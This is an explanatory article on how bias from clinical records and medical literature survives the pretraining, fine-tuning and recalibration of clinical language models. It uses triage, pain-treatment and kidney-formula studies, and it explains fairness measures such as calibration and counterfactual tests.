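# How training-data bias survives fine-tuning and recalibration in clinical language models

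## Clinical language models, how they are trained and adapted, and what counts as bias

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it write, summarise and answer questions. Clinical language models are those used on medical text or for medical tasks. Some are general-purpose products, and others are trained specifically for medicine. The medical text they learn from records unequal care as well as good care, and a model can learn from both. Developers then adapt the model to a particular job in several steps. Bias from the original text can persist through each step, and some steps can add new bias.

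### How a hospital adapts a general model

Many emergency departments sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that runs from level 1, for patients who need a life-saving intervention at once, to level 5, for those who need only a physical examination. Triage nurses assign the level quickly and with limited information. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, cite studies in which only about 30 to 50% of assignments were correct. They adapted Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that Alibaba publishes for anyone to download, to suggest the level. For this they used the records of a large academic children's hospital. The model has about seven billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and is small enough to run on a hospital's own machines.

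Alibaba had already done the pretraining, the first and largest stage. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a huge body of general text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. Nobody marks the text as accurate or fair beforehand.

A developer can then continue the same procedure on medical text, such as hospital notes and journal articles. This further pretraining usually changes all the weights again. Aljohani and colleagues skipped it, and their results suggest they lost little. For comparison, they also tried older models, including ClinicalBERT, a version of the general model BERT with further pretraining on clinical notes. After they trained both on the triage task, ClinicalBERT disagreed with the nurses in 30.4% of cases and BERT in 29.3%. *Small Language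 Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) likewise reports that general-purpose models tended to outperform medical ones on several tasks. The question is still open, and SmartHospital.NRW, a publicly funded German hospital project, took it up in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026).

Fine-tuning trains the model on the hospital's own decisions. Each training example has a label, the recorded answer that the model should reproduce. Here the examples were 117,247 visits, each with a short case summary and, as its label, the triage level the nurse had assigned. Qwen2.5-7B itself generated the summaries from the triage records. A physician checked 50 of them and judged 90% faithful; most of the rest had left something out. The model's triage level differed from the nurse's in 51.7% of 353 test cases before fine-tuning and in 25.9% afterwards.

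That is a large gain in agreement with nurses, but not necessarily in correctness. When physicians reviewed the first 100 test cases, they agreed with the nurse's level in 74. A model that copied the nurses perfectly would still have differed from the physicians in about a quarter of those cases. Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on such labels may reproduce existing practice. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to fine-tune with what later happened to the patient as the target instead of a clinician's judgment.

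Fine-tuning can change all the weights or only a small added set. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains an addition to some of them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices (a grid of numbers), the adapted model uses

W + (α/r)BA

in its place, where B and A are two narrow matrices, r is the width they share and α is a fixed scaling factor. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers. With r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers for that grid, less than 1% as many, and W itself stays exactly as pretraining left it. Aljohani and colleagues used a variant called QLoRA, which also compresses the frozen weights to save memory. A still lighter method, prefix tuning, trains a few extra vectors that accompany the input at each layer of the model and leaves all the original weights alone.

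Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, compared these methods on 2,083 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a research database of US hospital records. For the model Qwen3-4B, exact agreement with the recorded triage level was 48.1% with instructions alone, 64.3% with prefix tuning, 66.0% with LoRA and 65.4% with full fine-tuning. A small addition can therefore change a model's answers about as much as retraining the whole model. But prefix tuning made Mistral-7B perform worse than it did with instructions alone. Zhang and colleagues left performance across patient subgroups to future work, so we can't tell from their figures which patients received the wrong levels.

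Preference training uses comparisons instead of single correct answers. People or other models judge which of two responses is better, and training changes the weights to make the preferred kind more probable. The developers of general chatbots usually do this before a hospital receives the model. The children's hospital project added no such stage. If it had, clinicians might have read two explanations of a triage level and picked the one they would rather have on screen. Training would then have shifted the model toward their preferences, whether or not those preferences were sound.

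Prompting does not change a model's weights. A prompt is the text the model receives when it is used. In their prompt, Zhang and colleagues instructed the model to act as a nurse with triage experience, defined the five levels, and supplied the patient's history, vital signs and demographic details. The demographic details came from records that include sex and race. A developer can also insert reference material into the prompt, but this does not always help. When Aljohani and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model passages from the official triage handbook, its disagreement with the nurses rose from 25.9% to 66.2%.

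Recalibration comes last and usually doesn't change the model's weights either. Suppose the model gives many patients a 20% chance of needing urgent care, but the hospital's records show that 30% of them needed it. Recalibration uses the model's probabilities and the recorded outcomes to fit a rule that changes 20% to 30%.

### Who uses these models, and for what

In 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, which produces new text, more than double the share a year earlier. This figure comes from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which analysed 2,203 hospitals from a national survey. The most common use was ambient documentation, in which software listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note (73% of hospitals). Hospitals also used generative AI for messages to patients (42%), discharge summaries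 (34%) and chatbots for patients (32%). Just over half (54%) used AI for clinical decision support, a category that also includes older predictive software. Triage suggestions like those at the children's hospital fall into this category, but notes, messages and summaries reach more patients and can also describe one group differently from another. In the UK, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reports that one in four general practitioners in a 2025 survey used generative AI, most often for documentation, and that 95% of those users had received no professional training in it.

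Patients increasingly consult the models directly. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, found that 34% of US adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is a form of triage. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. In an earlier KFF poll, almost a fifth of users named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. The editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) repeats OpenAI's own figure that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

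### Five things called bias

People apply the word "bias" to faults that have different causes and need different repairs. Five of them matter here.

- Association bias is a learned link between a patient group and a clinical judgment that the patient's condition does not justify. A model might suggest a less urgent level for a woman with chest pain than for a man whose note is otherwise identical.
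- A model can also read group membership from proxies, which are details that stand in for it. A note that never mentions race may still give it away through the patient's neighbourhood, language or insurance.
- Label bias arises when the recorded outcome misstates the real one by different amounts for different groups. If nurses have rated Black children's pain as less urgent than it was, their triage levels teach a model to do the same.
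- A performance gap is a difference between groups in how often the model is right. A model might miss 10% of heart attacks in men and 25% in women.
- Faulty measurement puts the error into the inputs before the model receives them. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, read less accurately on dark skin, and a falsely normal reading can make a very ill patient look stable.

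These faults can occur together, and fixing one may not fix the others. Deleting race from the record does not eliminate association bias, because other inputs can act as proxies for race. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*, call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and judge it insufficient for that reason. They point to image models that identified a patient's race from chest X-rays even after researchers had removed bone-density information and severely degraded the images. Deleting race would also leave errors in pulse oximeter readings uncorrected.

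### Calibration, counterfactual tests and error rates by group

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Let Y = 1 mean that the outcome occurs, for instance that a patient needs urgent care, and let S be the model's score between 0 and 1. Calibration requires, for every score s that the model gives,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

Of all the patients with a score of 0.2, in other words, 20% should turn out to need urgent care. Calibration within a group asks for the same among the members of each group a, where A is the patient's group:

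P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s.

The second condition is stricter. If two equally large groups of patients score 0.2, and 15% of one group and 25% of the other need urgent care, the model is calibrated overall at that score but overestimates risk for the first group and underestimates it for the second. In practice, Y is whatever the hospital recorded, so label bias in the records also biases the calibration check.

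A counterfactual test runs the model on two copies of a case that differ only in a patient characteristic, and the model passes if its output is the same for both. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, built such a test from the records of Bordeaux University Hospital. They fine-tuned one model to imitate the recorded triage decisions and had a second model rewrite each case with the patient's sex reversed. Changing the sex in French also alters articles, adjectives and participles, so two reviewers checked 500 of the French rewrites to confirm that they preserved the medical content. The results also depended on what was swapped, since changing only the sex field and changing only the words of the note shifted the predictions in opposite directions.

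Evaluators can compare error rates without any rewriting by sorting real patients into groups and counting how often the model is wrong in each. One common standard, equalized odds, requires the model to flag the same share of truly urgent patients in every group, and also the same share of non-urgent patients in every group. This comparison requires a reliable record of who was truly urgent, and Guerra-Adames and colleagues point out that triage has no agreed gold standard for this. A counterfactual test can reveal a difference in treatment without such a standard, but it cannot show which of the two answers was right.

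A model can pass either check and fail the other. A triage model that ignores every mention of race passes the counterfactual test on every case, because replacing "Black" with "white" never changes its answer. But if pulse oximeters overstate the oxygen levels of dark-skinned patients, the model will still miss more of the urgent cases among them, and the test won't detect this because both copies of each case contain the same faulty reading. Conversely, a model might miss some heart attacks in women that it would catch in men, and equally many cases of appendicitis in men that it would catch in women. Its overall error rates for men and women would match, and only the counterfactual test or a separate error count for each disease would reveal the bias.

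Calibration does not guarantee equal error rates either. In this invented example, the model gives every patient a score of 0.8 or 0.2, and the hospital treats 0.8 as urgent.

| | Group A (100 patients) | Group B (100 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 | 50 patients, 40 truly urgent | 20 patients, 16 truly urgent |
| Score 0.2 | 50 patients, 10 truly urgent | 80 patients, 16 truly urgent |
| Urgent patients flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
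| Non-urgent patients flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated within both groups, but the model misses half of the urgent patients in group B and only a fifth of those in group A. Whenever a condition is more common in one group than another and the model is imperfect, calibration within groups and equalized odds cannot both hold, so someone has to decide which matters more for the task.

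### When a different answer is the right one

Medical judgments should account for some differences between groups. Sudden pain in the lower abdomen may signal an ectopic pregnancy in a young woman but not in a young man, so it may be appropriate for a model's answer to change with the patient's sex. Guerra-Adames and colleagues therefore count a difference as bias only if it has no clinical justification. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) define bias more broadly, as any systematic variation in outputs by characteristics such as gender, race or age. They found bias in 22 of the 24 studies they reviewed. This is good evidence that model outputs often vary with the patient's group, but weaker evidence of harm, because the definition does not separate justified from unjustified variation and because, as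 Omar and colleagues note, studies with negative results are less likely to be published.

Deciding which differences are justified can be hard. Chen and colleagues give a fairly clear case from lung cancer. Mutations in the EGFR gene, which guide the choice of drug, appeared in 51.4% of the Asian patients in one large study, so a model that predicts such mutations might do better with information about ancestry. Their other case is the formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Its developers saw that it underestimated kidney function in Black patients and added a correction for race, which made it more accurate on the best data they had. But the pattern in those data may have come from poor access to care, late screening and the exclusion of some groups from older research. With the correction, fewer Black patients were diagnosed with chronic kidney disease, referred to a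 specialist or evaluated for a transplant.

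## How unequal care enters medical notes, labels and texts

When the old kidney formula overstated how well Black patients' kidneys were working, their charts showed a reassuring number, and patients who weren't referred to a specialist had no specialist's notes. Journals and textbooks also printed the formula repeatedly. A language model can learn from all of this, just as it can learn from the treatment a doctor chose or the adjective a nurse used.

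Hospital records and published text usually reach a model at different stages. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched large public pretraining datasets and found that the shorthand of hospital notes is often very rare in them. The abbreviation AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") occurs 10,766 times in the discharge notes of MIMIC-IV but an estimated 12 times in Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Bias in notes and triage levels therefore tends to enter when someone trains a model on hospital records, while bias in the medical literature enters during pretraining. Commercial developers rarely disclose their training text, so their models may not fit this pattern.

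### Decisions that become labels

No test measures pain, so clinicians judge it, and their judgments differ by the patient's race. *Ethnicity and analgesic practice* (Todd, Deaton and colleagues, 2000) compared 217 patients who came to an Atlanta emergency department with broken arms or legs. Staff gave painkillers to 74% of the white patients and 57% of the Black patients, although the charts recorded similar complaints of pain. The review *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism* describes the same pattern and adds that Black patients who get painkillers receive smaller amounts.

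Bias can also affect which drug a patient gets. *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany* cites a Johns Hopkins study of care after surgery, in which Black patients were 74% more likely than white patients to receive opioids alone. The alternative, a combination of painkillers, controls pain better and makes dependence less likely. A check that only counted opioid prescriptions would miss this gap. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on such records, these prescriptions become the labels.

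Triage levels have the same weakness. In *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) compared the triage levels assigned at 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California with the care patients then received. The level was not urgent enough for the patient's condition in 3.3% of visits (undertriage) and too urgent in 28.9% (overtriage). Compared with white patients, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage.

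The difference in undertriage is only about half a percentage point. But both undertriage and overtriage were more common for Black patients, so these triage levels are a less reliable guide to how urgent a Black patient's condition is. The true gap in undertriage may be larger, because this kind of check misses urgent patients who never got the treatment they needed.

Some influences on a triage decision are never recorded. *Learning to Unveil* cites research that links an untrustworthy-looking face to a lower chance of priority treatment in emergency units. The training data include the triage level the nurse assigned but not the patient's face, so a model may learn to associate the lower priority with something else in the note.

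### How clinicians describe patients

Notes can also contain stigmatizing language, wording that doubts, blames or belittles the patient. "Noncompliant" is a common example, and so is "claims" where "says" would do. Three studies have counted such wording by race:

- Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, analysed 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre. Black patients had 2.54 times the odds of white patients of having at least one negative descriptor in their notes.
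- Beach, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Testimonial Injustice*, examined 9,251 clinic notes on 3,374 patients. Notes on Black patients had 1.48 times the odds of putting the patient's words in quotation marks, which can signal disbelief, and 1.25 times the odds of containing a judgment word such as "claims" or "insists".
- Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched 48,651 admission notes on 29,783 patients. Only 2.5% contained a term from their list, and the share was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

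Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 6% of white patients had a negative descriptor, 2.54 times the odds would mean that about 14% of Black patients had one. The three studies used different word lists, so the sizes of the differences they found are hard to compare, but all the differences were in the same direction.

These counts don't prove that the clinicians were prejudiced. A patient may really have stopped taking a drug, in which case "noncompliant" is accurate but omits the reason. A patient who couldn't afford the drug and one who ignored advice can get the same description, and a model that learns from the note has only that description. In experiments from 2026, such wording also skewed language models' decisions.

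The same word can also mean different things in different notes. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, compiled 55 loaded terms from these studies and others. Clinicians then labelled 1,015 passages from New York maternity notes as stigmatizing, privileging (favourable to the patient) or neutral. Landi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on these passages and tested it with a measure that penalises both missed passages and false alarms. The model scored 0.96 out of 1 on other passages from the same hospital system, but below 0.70 on discharge notes from a Boston hospital. A hospital that wants to find and remove such language before training probably can't use another hospital's filter unchanged.

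### Missing records and the kidney formula

Patients who get less care also have less in their records, and people who never reach a hospital have no hospital record. *Does ethnicity affect pain management for people with advanced disease?*, a review, cites two US studies in which significantly fewer Black patients received an initial pain assessment. In a third study, staff had used a pain scale for only 25% of African American and 29% of Hispanic patients. When no score is recorded, severe pain and no pain can look the same in the data.

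The kidney formula created gaps of this kind, and they got in the way when the US transplant system tried to repair the damage. Muscles produce creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, so a high level in the blood suggests poor kidney function. Studies had found higher average creatinine in Black people. The formula of 2009 therefore worked out an estimate from creatinine, age and sex, and then adjusted it for race:

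estimated kidney function = (estimate from creatinine, age and sex) × 1.159 if the patient is Black.

US patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A white patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with an identical blood test did not, because their estimate was 18 × 1.159 = 20.9.

Before 2021, laboratories typically reported two estimates of kidney function, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, as a kidney specialist explained in HCPLive's *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. That year, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula without race. According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national transplant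 policy, required race-free estimates for new registrations from June 2022. This didn't help Black patients who had already joined the transplant waiting list late. In 2023, a further policy required every transplant programme to identify these patients and restore their lost waiting time. Programmes had until 3 January 2024 to certify that they had done so (OPTN, 2024).

The policy seems to have worked, at least at first. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports on a study of 181,314 transplant candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 had received a median of 1.7 years of extra waiting time. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, but did not change significantly among other candidates. Rates then declined slowly at the same pace in both groups.

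But a programme could only restore waiting time if old blood tests showed when the patient would have qualified. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. Of these, 104 (38.1%) lacked the necessary laboratory records, and only 109 (39.8%) regained waiting time. Those who regained none were more likely to have only recent blood tests from dialysis on file. In such charts, kidney disease can seem to begin when dialysis does, and a model trained on them would have no data on the earlier decline.

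### Where the removal of race from clinical tools stands

KFF's November policy brief, *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have moved away from race-based tools. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that by May 2026, medical societies had removed race from their formulas for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies refused to remove it from calculators for chest surgery and fracture risk because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients. At least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity.

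Even the old kidney formula is still used in some places. McGovern (2026) notes in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the new version unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide switch to the new version for medication decisions.

The effects on care have been mixed. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients moved onto or up the kidney transplant list after twelve Philadelphia-area health systems adopted the race-free formula. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Race Adjustment in Health Algorithms* discusses "Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough", the first study of how the formula affected care decisions. The study found that the formula did not change how often doctors at Stanford's own health system referred Black patients to kidney specialists.

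Removing race from a formula also doesn't make it neutral. Lung tests compare the air a patient can blow out with the amount expected of a healthy person. The older standard used a lower expected amount for Black patients, so it could class damage from pollution or hazardous work as normal. The new one uses an average across racial groups. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that this is equivalent to assuming such exposures cause 62% of the gap in lung function between Black and white adults. More Black patients may now get a diagnosis they need, but a worse score can also count against someone who applies to be a firefighter or needs surgery for lung cancer.

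### Why discarded ideas stay in the text

A new guideline changes what laboratories report, but a journal article from 2012 still contains the old race-adjusted formula. A model learns from both texts in the same way during pretraining. Newer articles that criticise the race adjustment often describe it too, so it appears even more often in the training data. The model may learn the criticism along with the formula, but nothing in next-word prediction makes the later view override the earlier one.

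Such material is difficult for developers to filter out. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical collection of 89 billion tokens, mostly from journal articles and abstracts. The team filtered it by language, licence, subject and length and removed duplicates, but the paper describes no filter for superseded advice. Removing duplicates would not help much, since thousands of different articles can contain the same formula. A cut-off date would not help much either, because it would discard sound older research along with the bad. Clinical guidelines, where a correction is most likely to appear, made up about 0.03% of the collection.

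False beliefs about the body have persisted similarly. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) asked 222 white medical students and residents to rate the pain of a Black and a white patient with similar injuries or illnesses. The trainees also judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of them false. About half rated at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. In *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences*, Lujan and DiCarlo (2024) note that 40% of the first- and second-year students believed Black people have thicker skin.

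Trainees who held more of these beliefs rated the Black patient's pain lower than the white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment. Those who did not hold them showed no bias in their treatment recommendations. The patients were fictional, and the link between beliefs and decisions does not prove that one caused the other.

### What the models repeated

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four commercial models (ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude) nine questions, five times each. Physicians reviewed every answer. All four models repeated debunked claims about race at least some of the time.

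The errors depended on the topic and the wording. When asked how to calculate kidney function, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes brought in race unprompted and justified it with false claims about Black people's muscle mass. On lung capacity, the models used race only if the question mentioned it. All four models described racial differences in skin thickness that do not exist. All four correctly rejected the idea that white people have larger brains, and GPT-4 was right about pain thresholds in every run. Omiye and colleagues suggest that preference training may have corrected the most notorious falsehoods and left more technical ones in place. That is plausible, but the companies had not disclosed enough about their training for anyone to test this.

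Language models have since endorsed some of these ideas. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated Hoffman's experiment with two models. GPT-4 endorsed 9% of the false statements and Gemini Pro 24%, compared with 12% for the original trainees. The models' pain ratings did not differ significantly by race overall. Across humans and models together, false beliefs were associated with lower pain ratings for Black patients, but the estimate was very imprecise. The prompts also gave each model the age, sex and training year of a real trainee, so the answers may partly imitate a medical student's.

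Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the kidney adjustment directly in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They invented 20,000 patients, gave each patient's age, sex, creatinine and race to three models, and asked them to estimate kidney function. They then fitted the official formula's structure to the answers to find the multiplier by which each model raised its estimate for a Black patient. A model that ignored race would have a multiplier of 1.

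| | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Official formula, 2009 | 1.159 |
| Official formula, 2021 | none |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4 had come close to reproducing the withdrawn adjustment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same generation, made almost no adjustment. Newer models have since replaced all three, and we can't infer from these figures how current ones would answer.

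None of these tests can trace an answer to the text behind it, because the companies keep their training data private. Jia and colleagues came closer by searching open collections. For each of 12 disputed medical claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, they looked for documents in which the two key terms appeared close together. GPT-4o then classified a sample of these documents as supporting or opposing the claim. In Dolma, one of these collections, 31% of the documents that took a side supported the link between vaccines and autism, an estimated 46,000 documents. The share was 61% for the claim that fluoride causes cancer and 66% for the claim that magnet therapy treats arthritis.

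Jia and colleagues also tested the claims on four general models. When asked directly whether there was any evidence for a claim, the models supported it in 10% of answers. When the question was worded as if the claim were true ("How does X cause Y?"), they supported it in 31%. Models with extra medical training did no better on the direct question (17%) and only slightly better on the loaded one (27%). With 12 claims and four general models, 10% is only about five answers, so small differences mean little. Still, all three models with public training data failed to deny the fluoride and magnet claims, which had the highest shares of supporting documents. In the two models for which the researchers compared both measures, that share predicted false answers better than the number of supporting documents did.

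This suggests that adding refutations of a false claim could help even if the false text remains. However, none of the 12 claims concerned race, and most of the supporting documents came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles. Filtering out unreliable sources could remove many of those documents, but it would keep the race-adjusted kidney formula, because peer-reviewed journals published it.

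## How pretraining ties patient groups to clinical judgments

A developer can search a training collection for the old kidney formula in order to remove it, but many links between patient groups and clinical judgments aren't stated in any one document. They are patterns across thousands of notes and articles, in which certain words appear more often near mentions of one group than another. A model learns these patterns in pretraining because of how its predictions are scored.

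### Why prediction copies frequencies

After each prediction, the training program calculates a penalty, called the loss, from the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The lower that probability was, the higher the loss. Suppose a context c occurs many times in the training text, and the word w follows it a fraction q(w | c) of the time. If the model gives w the probability p(w | c), its average loss in that context is

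L = −Σ q(w | c) · ln p(w | c),

summed over all possible words. The loss is lowest when p(w | c) equals q(w | c) for every word. So the best score goes to the model that reproduces the text's conditional frequencies, meaning how often each word follows a given context.

Suppose, as an invented example, that "noncompliant" follows "The patient, a Black man, was" 6% of the time in clinical notes, but follows the same words about a white man 2.5% of the time. If we count only whether the next word is "noncompliant", a model that predicts 6% for the Black patient has an average loss of 0.227. A model that predicts 2.5% for both men has an average loss of 0.245 on the sentence about the Black patient, so training pushes its prediction for him up toward 6%. The loss is the same whether or not the description was fair. Through the same process, a model learns that sickle cell disease is more common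 in Black patients, which is true and useful.

Real models only approximate these frequencies. Most sentences occur once, so a model has to estimate from similar ones, and two models can generalise differently from the same text. A model also uses the same weights for every sentence, so what it learns about a group in one context can affect its predictions in another.

### Disease in the text and disease in the population

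A model that reproduced its training text perfectly could still be wrong about patients, because people don't write about diseases in proportion to how often each group has them. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) measured this mismatch in models that newer ones have since replaced. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial or ethnic groups in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. They then tested two families of models trained only on the Pile, Pythia and Mamba, by comparing the probabilities the models gave to sentences saying that a disease's patients were "usually" Black, white, Asian and so on. For 15 of the diseases, US survey data gave the real prevalence in each group.

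In the Pile, white was the group mentioned most often with 87 of the 89 diseases, but in the survey data, Indigenous people often had the highest prevalence. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between the models' rankings and the rankings by real prevalence was close to 0 at every model size.

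The models' rankings were usually closer to the Pile's than to actual disease prevalence, especially for gender. For race, the match with the Pile was also poor. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while the Pile's word counts put Indigenous people in that position for 86 of the 89. *Cross-Care* is good evidence that the models' rankings did not reflect who gets which disease, but weaker evidence that the rankings came from the training text.

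The word counts may be part of the problem. They included phrases such as "white blood cells", because software that could separate these from references to race was too slow for so much text. A common word like "white" will also appear near almost any disease, and we can't tell from this how often it follows a particular sentence about that disease.

Larger models trained on other text did no better. Among versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, in four languages, the highest τ between a model's ranking and real prevalence was 0.33, and the median was −0.05. Qwen1.5 tended to rank Asian people first in English and Chinese, but Black people first in Spanish and French. The questions all concerned the United States, so knowledge of the diseases can't explain the difference between languages. Meditron, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on medical text, ranked the groups differently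 from the original but no more accurately.

### The same text in three different models

Training new models on different text collections, while keeping the rest of the procedure the same, isolates the effect of the text more cleanly. Maslenkova and colleagues used their medical collection of 89 billion tokens and samples of equal size from two web collections, SlimPajama and FineWeb. They trained three small models on each collection, using the architectures (internal designs) of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral. The nine models had 124 to 179 million weights.

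The test used 72 exam cases about patients in pain. The researchers cut each case off after the mention of pain and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". They then measured how the probability of nine opioids changed when the case named the patient's ethnicity. The score is the number of opioids that became significantly more probable minus the number that became significantly less probable. These are the scores for patients described as American Indian or Alaska Native:

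| Architecture | Medical collection | SlimPajama | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −3 | −1 | −9 |
| Llama 3 | +9 | +6 | +8 |
| Mistral | +6 | −5 | −3 |

After training on the same FineWeb text, the GPT-2 model made all nine opioids less probable for these patients, while the Llama 3 model made eight of them more probable. The text alone therefore did not determine the direction of the bias, and Maslenkova and colleagues do not establish what did. Training on medical text changed the Mistral score from negative to positive, but none of the three medical models scored zero.

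These scores compare a case that names an ethnicity with one that doesn't, so they don't directly compare two groups. In the GPT-2 model trained on FineWeb, describing the patient as Black made eight opioids less probable, and describing the patient as white made seven less probable. Most of that effect seems to come from mentioning any ethnicity at all. The Llama 3 model trained on medical text did separate the two groups, with scores of +7 for Black patients and +3 for white patients, but we can't tell how large the difference is, because a drug whose probability barely rose counts the same as one whose probability doubled.

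The choice of training text had a more consistent effect for age. All three medical models made opioids more probable for children (+5, +5 and +3) and less probable for elderly patients (−2, −4 and −2). The models trained on SlimPajama scored +3, 0 and +5 for elderly patients. So medical text can add its own bias, and choosing it over web text may only replace one pattern of bias with another.

All nine models were tiny by current standards, and one completed a chest pain case by prescribing a heart-lung transplant. Maslenkova and colleagues suspect that larger models would be less sensitive to demographic details, but they haven't tested this. The medical collection contained no hospital notes, so the experiment also doesn't show how training on them would have affected the models.

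### Notes without the word for race

Deleting every mention of race from a note still leaves proxies for it. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, measured how much these proxies reveal about a patient's race. They used nursing notes on 28,032 patients in MIMIC-III, a database of records from a Boston hospital, and on 29,807 patients at a New York hospital. They removed words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian" from both sets. They also stripped the New York notes of area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that could act as proxies. They then trained simple models, most of which used only word frequencies, to tell Black patients from white ones.

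The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 on the Boston notes and 0.78 on the New York notes. The AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen white patient. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common in Black patients. Others were personal, such as "Bible" and "kosher". A third kind may point to differences in care. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" predicted that a patient was white, although nurses should look for these signs in everyone. Nurses may be missing the signs on darker skin, but the notes alone aren't enough to establish that. Even among married women, 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients had the word "husband" in their notes.

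Deleting a short list of additional words would not stop models from predicting race from the notes. When the researchers removed the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUC for predicting race fell only to 0.73. They also trained SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to predict race from the notes. In one example, adding "Loving and caring" to a passage about a patient's family changed SciBERT's prediction from Black to white.

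People may not notice such clues. When 42 physicians read redacted notes and guessed each patient's race, they were right 54% of the time and described about three quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The model would also have scored about half on these ten notes, because the researchers chose four it got right, four it got wrong and two it was unsure about, so the result isn't a fair comparison between physicians and the model. It does suggest that a clinician who checks a redacted note can't be relied on to see that it still carries information about race.

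That information does harm only if a model uses it to make biased recommendations. To test this, Adam and colleagues simulated biased treatment decisions for 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients from the Boston database. They randomly assigned half of the patients a condition that called for treatment, then assigned the treatment unequally by race. In one version, 80% of eligible white patients and 70% of eligible Black patients received it. They trained a model on these decisions, giving it the redacted notes and whether each patient had the condition. Its recommendations had a racial gap of 3 percentage points. When the gap in the training decisions was 30 points, the gap in the recommendations was nearly 10.

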